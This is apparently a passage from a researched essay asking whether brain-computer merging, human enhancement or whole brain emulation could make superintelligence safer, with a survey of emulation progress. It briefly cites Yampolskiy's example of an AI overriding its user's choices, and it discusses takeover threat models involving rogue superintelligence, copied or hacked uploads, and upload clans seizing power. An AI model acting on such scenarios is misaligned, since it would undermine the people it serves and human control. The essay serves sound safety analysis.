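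*Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes solving AI safety with superhuman minds organised much like a natural brain. It includes both uploads and people with implants in this group. The resemblance is much weaker for people with implants, because an ordinary AI model linked to a person's brain doesn't work like a brain and may be far more powerful than the person's own.

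Even an AI that acts in its user's interest could take control away from them by making their decisions. Yampolskiy imagines a self-driving car that stops at the gym without being told to, because it predicts that its passenger would benefit from a workout.

There would also still be AI systems that aren't connected to anyone. Even if every linked person kept good values, a company or government could build a separate superintelligence with bad goals, and because of the bottleneck it would probably be faster than the linked people. Musk might answer that billions of linked people could police it together. But they would need AI layers powerful enough to stop it and reliable enough to trust. Anyone who could build those layers would already have solved the alignment problem, and could use them for defence without connecting them to brains.

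Russell objects to the idea in *Human Compatible* (2019). If people need brain surgery to survive their own technology, he suggests, they have probably made a mistake. Musk could agree but say the mistake is now unavoidable, since his warnings had no effect. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that limits on AI would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion. He suspects that humanity will "roll the dice" and need a faster fusion of people and machines to keep its grasp on the world. His argument is a serious one against relying on limits, but it doesn't show that fusion would work.

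### Which would come first

Merging also has to happen before superintelligence arrives, and the advocates' own dates make that look unlikely. Kurzweil expects human-level AI before the brain link, and Musk expects AI to surpass all of humanity in about five years. Neuralink has only just won approval for a late-stage trial in seriously ill people.

Implants have improved quickly by medical standards. Zheng and Meister cite a 2021 implant that decoded handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second. Five years later, Neuralink's record is about seven and a half times that rate, though the two tests aren't strictly comparable. But these gains have brought patients closer to what healthy people do with their hands, and Jiang's argument implies that going far beyond that will be harder.

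AI developers release stronger models every few months and can copy each one onto thousands of machines, while surgeons have to implant brain interfaces in one person at a time. Neuralink has implanted its device in a few dozen people in nearly three years, and even at a million operations a year, reaching a billion people would take a thousand years. A method without surgery, like the one Merge Labs is developing, could spread much faster, but the company's co-founder expects the work to take many years. Linking only a small group to AI before superintelligence arrives would be easier, but that group would then hold the power, one of the outcomes Musk wanted to prevent.

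AI might speed up the neuroscience. But Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for halting the development of superintelligence, call the project of getting humans to keep up with AI "doomed." In the book's online supplement, *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, they ask whether a half-finished understanding of how brains store information would inspire AI researchers before biologists could complete it. If so, work on brain interfaces would bring superintelligence closer.

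### Enhanced people as alignment researchers

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think enhanced humans could ever match a superintelligence. They still want humanity to enhance people, because they hope smarter people could help find a way out of the danger.

They give their reason in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, another page of the supplement. The alignment problem may be too hard for today's best researchers. An AI clever enough to solve it instead would also be clever enough to be dangerous, and nobody could reliably check whether its proposals were safe. A more intelligent person might solve it without posing the same risk, because they would start out with human motives.

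To work as protection, merging has to keep people level with AI for as long as AI improves, and it has to reach enough of them to keep humanity in charge. Enhancement for research could succeed if it made just a few people clever enough to solve one problem, because AI could then overtake them without endangering anyone.

The research does not need a brain interface either. Bostrom thought interfaces were unlikely to produce superintelligence but was more hopeful about biological enhancement. He suggested that genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member was cleverer than anyone who has ever lived. Children born that way would need around two decades to grow up and train, so they could help only if AI development slowed or stopped. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this kind of limit and say that enhancement is no substitute for a halt.

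The enhanced people might also go to work for AI companies and bring superintelligence closer. A halt would reduce that risk while it lasted, which is another reason the plan depends on one.

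## Would uploaded minds be safer than designed AI?

An upload would not depend on a slow biological brain. Itskov wanted uploads so that people could outlive their bodies, but some AI safety researchers have considered them because, if superhuman minds are coming anyway, it might be safer for the first ones to be copies of people than programs designed from scratch.

### The case for uploading people first

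In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon notes that values differ starkly between animal species. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can.) She thinks the range of possible values is much wider still, so designing an AI with the right ones is like threading a needle. An upload would have a person's values from the start if the copy was faithful, so nobody would have to write down everything people care about, which Russell thinks developers can't do.

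People also know roughly how other people behave, so governments could prepare safeguards for uploads before the technology arrived. That would be much harder with an AI whose design nobody had seen yet.

Uploads might also work on the alignment problem quickly. Salamon imagines a country that gets uploads four years before its rivals and runs them a thousand times faster than living people. Its researchers would have 4,000 years to make AI safe. They would also speed up whenever computers did, so the AI programs they were studying wouldn't seem to get faster.

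More recent estimates are much less optimistic. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo from 2026, estimates that an upload would run at up to about five times human speed, so the four-year lead would give it up to about 20 years of thinking time. Each upload would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a common AI chip, costing $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. At those prices, running 100 uploads continuously for a year would cost roughly $18 billion to $70 billion and produce at most 500 years of thinking. AI systems would do the same work far more cheaply, so the main reason to pay for uploads would be that people could trust them more.

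It is unclear whether people could trust uploaded minds. Bostrom says human motives "might or might not be reassuring," depending on one's view of human nature, and Salamon illustrated the downside with a picture of marching soldiers. An upload would also be in a position no human has experienced. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as very powerful and cut off from humanity, but still concludes that a faithful upload would be at least mostly aligned.

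### Copying, editing and hacking

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, discussed Itskov's plan on the radio station Voice of Russia in March 2012. In *The ethics of brain transplants and immortality*, Armstrong (2012) wrote that immortality would have "relatively... little effect." He expected people to develop new norms, some religious messages to change, and society to adapt. He saw the real danger in uploading, because anyone with access to a digital mind could copy, modify or rewind it, or split it into different identities. He argued that modern society depends too heavily on individual identity to be ready for that.

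Armstrong's short piece doesn't explain how this would lead to disaster, but Salamon describes several ways it could. Training a human expert takes decades, whereas copying a working upload would take about as long as copying any large file. Anyone with enough computers could turn one skilled person into a workforce of thousands. The copies would start with the same goals and could probably cooperate better than any group of strangers, so Salamon thinks a single "clan" of them could take over through business or hacking. A rich candidate could also win elections by making enough copies to form a majority of voters.

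An upload's owner could also reset it to a saved state. An employer could save an upload at its most productive moment and restart it from there whenever it grew tired, and a dictator could do the same at its most loyal moment. Salamon counts the ability to reset and retest a mind as a safety advantage because it would make uploads much more predictable than ordinary people. But this complicates the safety case, because the same controls would make an upload more useful to an owner with bad intentions.

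Even without a dictator, competition could change uploads' values. If engineers learned to separate job skills from the rest of a personality, uploads without an interest in friends or leisure might do more work for the same money, and employers would make more copies of them. Each edit might look harmless, but Salamon warns that edited brains "can become inhuman fast." The uploads would then have lost the human values that were the reason for preferring them to designed AI.

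Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that uploading would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their property rights over processor time. If thieves could easily take it, uploading would be more likely to destabilise relations between countries. An upload that could steal processor time could presumably multiply without paying for it. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour publishing the technology openly, which they think would make it safer if computers can be kept secure, but possibly more dangerous if they can't.

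They also think uploads would be safer if developed sooner, because slower processors would make the change more gradual. That argument is weaker than it was in 2014 because computers are now much faster. But if each upload still needs at least 10,000 advanced chips, nobody could create a billion uploads overnight.

Sandberg had spoken about the ethics of brain emulation at Itskov's New York congress in 2013 (Dambrot, 2013, *The world according to Itskov*). At the same congress, Randal Koene, the neuroscientist who coined the term "whole brain emulation," called hacked minds a "huge problem," Vice reported, and the only solution he could offer was to keep a backup. In a separate interview, Itskov answered that viruses and diseases already hack our bodies and that depression corrupts our minds. He thought a digital version might be easier to repair.

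Itskov has a point about repair, but the comparison with a virus leaves out the danger that a hacker could deliberately give an upload new goals or put it to work. A backup would restore the victim but wouldn't stop a stolen copy from working for the thief.

### Whether the person survives

The philosopher Susan Schneider objects that an upload would not be the person who was scanned. People, like other objects, follow a continuous path through space, but an uploaded person would have to jump from a skull to a computer. A technician could also load the same scan onto several machines. Each resulting mind would remember being the original person, but they would be different individuals, so they couldn't all be that person, and none would have a better claim than the others.

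The usual reply is to replace the brain gradually. Ed Boyden, an MIT neuroscientist who also spoke at Itskov's congress, told Mark O'Connell for his book *To Be a Machine* that people would eventually be able to build replacements for parts of the brain. If surgeons replaced one small part at a time, and the patient stayed awake and noticed no difference, it would be hard to say when he had died. This answers the complaint about the jump fairly well, but it does less to address the one about copies, because a technician could still duplicate the finished artificial brain. Gradual replacement also doesn't fit Itskov's plan for a single transfer under anaesthetic.

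Whether an upload is the same person as the original matters more to Itskov's project than to the AI-risk argument. If the upload is only a copy, the original person has died and the project has failed, but the copy could still share that person's values and work on alignment. Whether uploads would be conscious matters to both, because a future run by minds that experience nothing would be a poor form of survival for humanity.

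### What the research might produce instead

Even someone who thinks uploads would be safe might not want to fund research on them. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a push towards uploading may instead produce neuromorphic AI, which imitates some of the brain's organisation without reproducing any particular brain. Engineers could build neuromorphic AI without scanning anybody, because they might need only some of the principles by which the brain learns and could design the rest themselves.

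Bostrom considers this the least safe kind of advanced AI. It could be as messy as a brain, and so hard to align, but it might lack safeguards that most people have, such as compassion. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, he wrote that even if the research got further, it would probably first produce a crude emulation with a "distorted human-ish mind."

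*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that solving anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent of the problem would be bad, because AI developers could use the partial results long before anyone could emulate a whole person. A single secret project might avoid this, but the author doubts that anyone could keep such a large project from leaking.

Researchers may also be tempted to fill gaps in their knowledge with machine learning, training the missing parts until the whole system performs well. Those parts could perform well without working as they do in a human. The post describes a hypothetical emulation that behaves just like a person for 30 seconds, then slowly diverges as its inhuman learning rules take effect. The 2026 memo raises a similar concern about the rules by which neurons change over hours and days. If these were slightly wrong, the upload might resemble someone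 after long-term drug use, still recognisable but with a different personality and different emotional control.

The danger of helping AI developers was probably greater in 2014 than it is now, because they have since made great progress without detailed maps of the brain. The gaps are a more lasting problem, and they weaken the claim that an upload would have human values, which was the main reason for wanting one.

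### The second transition

Even if the research succeeds and the first uploads cause no disaster, Bostrom points out, the world would then face "a second transition," from uploads to AI, which he regards as ultimately the more powerful form of machine intelligence. Unlike an upload, an AI isn't tied to the design of the human brain and can have whatever design works best. Salamon agrees that a world of uploads is "not a stable state." If human researchers can design an AGI, uploaded researchers can do it faster, unless somebody stops the research for good.

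An illustration with invented numbers makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose that creating AI first carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and creating uploads first carries only 10 per cent. The uploads then work on alignment and reduce the risk of the later AI stage to 12 per cent. The world reaches that stage only in the 90 per cent of cases where the uploads caused no catastrophe, so the total risk is:

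10% + (90% × 12%) = 20.8%

This is slightly worse than creating AI first, even though each stage is safer than the 20 per cent gamble. To find the break-even point, call the later risk *r*:

10% + (90% × *r*) = 20%, so *r* ≈ 11.1%

Creating uploads first is safer only if the later risk falls below about 11.1 per cent, so the uploads must remove nearly half of the original risk.

Suppose they do much better and get it down to 5 per cent. The total is then 14.5 per cent, a clear improvement. But if the research has an even chance of producing neuromorphic AI instead, which carries a 30 per cent risk, the overall risk of trying averages about 22 per cent, which is again worse than building AI first.

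The real figures are unknown, so much depends on whether uploads would make the second transition safer. Salamon thinks they probably would, because they would have more time and might coordinate better. Some people also expect uploads to change things more slowly than AI would, leaving more time to correct mistakes. Bostrom finds the reasons for this unclear, though he suggests that uploads might use hardware less efficiently and be harder to combine into one giant intellect. *Superintelligence 27 pathways and enablers*, from the same reading group as *SRG 4*, gives an unusual reason to expect sudden progress with emulation. An almost complete emulation might be useless, and adding the last missing piece could make it work all at once.

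### How far emulation has got

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which gives the same outputs as the original, from an emulation, which gives them for the same internal reasons. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model would probably make one up, while an emulation would remember it or report that it couldn't.

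By that standard, nobody has emulated a person or even a mouse, and researchers are still working on much smaller animals.

| Species | Neurons | Wiring mapped | What models have reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system | Basic movement in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | Roughly 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing not finished | Some eye control, and responses to moving scenery |
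| Fruit fly | Over 166,000, with the nerve cord | Whole brain and nerve cord | Activity behind feeding and grooming, and some behaviour in a virtual body |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 0.2 per cent of the brain | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | Less than a millionth of the brain | No person's behaviour, only test runs with simplified neurons |

The fruit fly attracted the most attention in 2026. In March the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, looked for banana and groomed itself. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that it had more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, the connections between neurons. According to Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fly. But Eon's technical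 account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), called the fly "very much a work-in-progress." M2's *Flies In The Machine* explained that the fly can't form long-term memories because its connections don't change with experience.

Eon built on a 2024 model by Philip Shiu and colleagues. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that the model is simple. Every neuron has the same electrical properties, and the strength of each connection is the number of synapses multiplied by a single constant, which the researchers found by trial and error. It is impressive that such a simple model reproduces any behaviour, but Mineault, a neuroscientist, writes that "we have not uploaded flies." A wiring map gives the number of connections between two neurons but leaves out their exact strength and delay, and much else.

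In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the largest brain map so far, a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Janelia, the research campus that led the work with partners, counted more than 166,000 neurons. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many. Wiring also varies little from fly to fly, whereas learning shapes a mammal's cortex far more. Success with flies is therefore weaker evidence about people than the neuron counts alone suggest.

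Max Schons, a co-author of the 2025 report, expects the first human emulation by the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. Itskov's date for Avatar C is 2035. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. Advanced AI could speed up the work, but according to the 2026 memo, a human upload would even then take at least about a year, because scientists would still have to grow neurons, test the method on mice, and slice and scan a brain.

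At the current pace of AI development, uploads will almost certainly arrive after superintelligent AI unless governments halt that development for decades. If they could sustain such a halt, there would be less need to hurry towards uploads, and ordinary or enhanced researchers could use the time to work on alignment.
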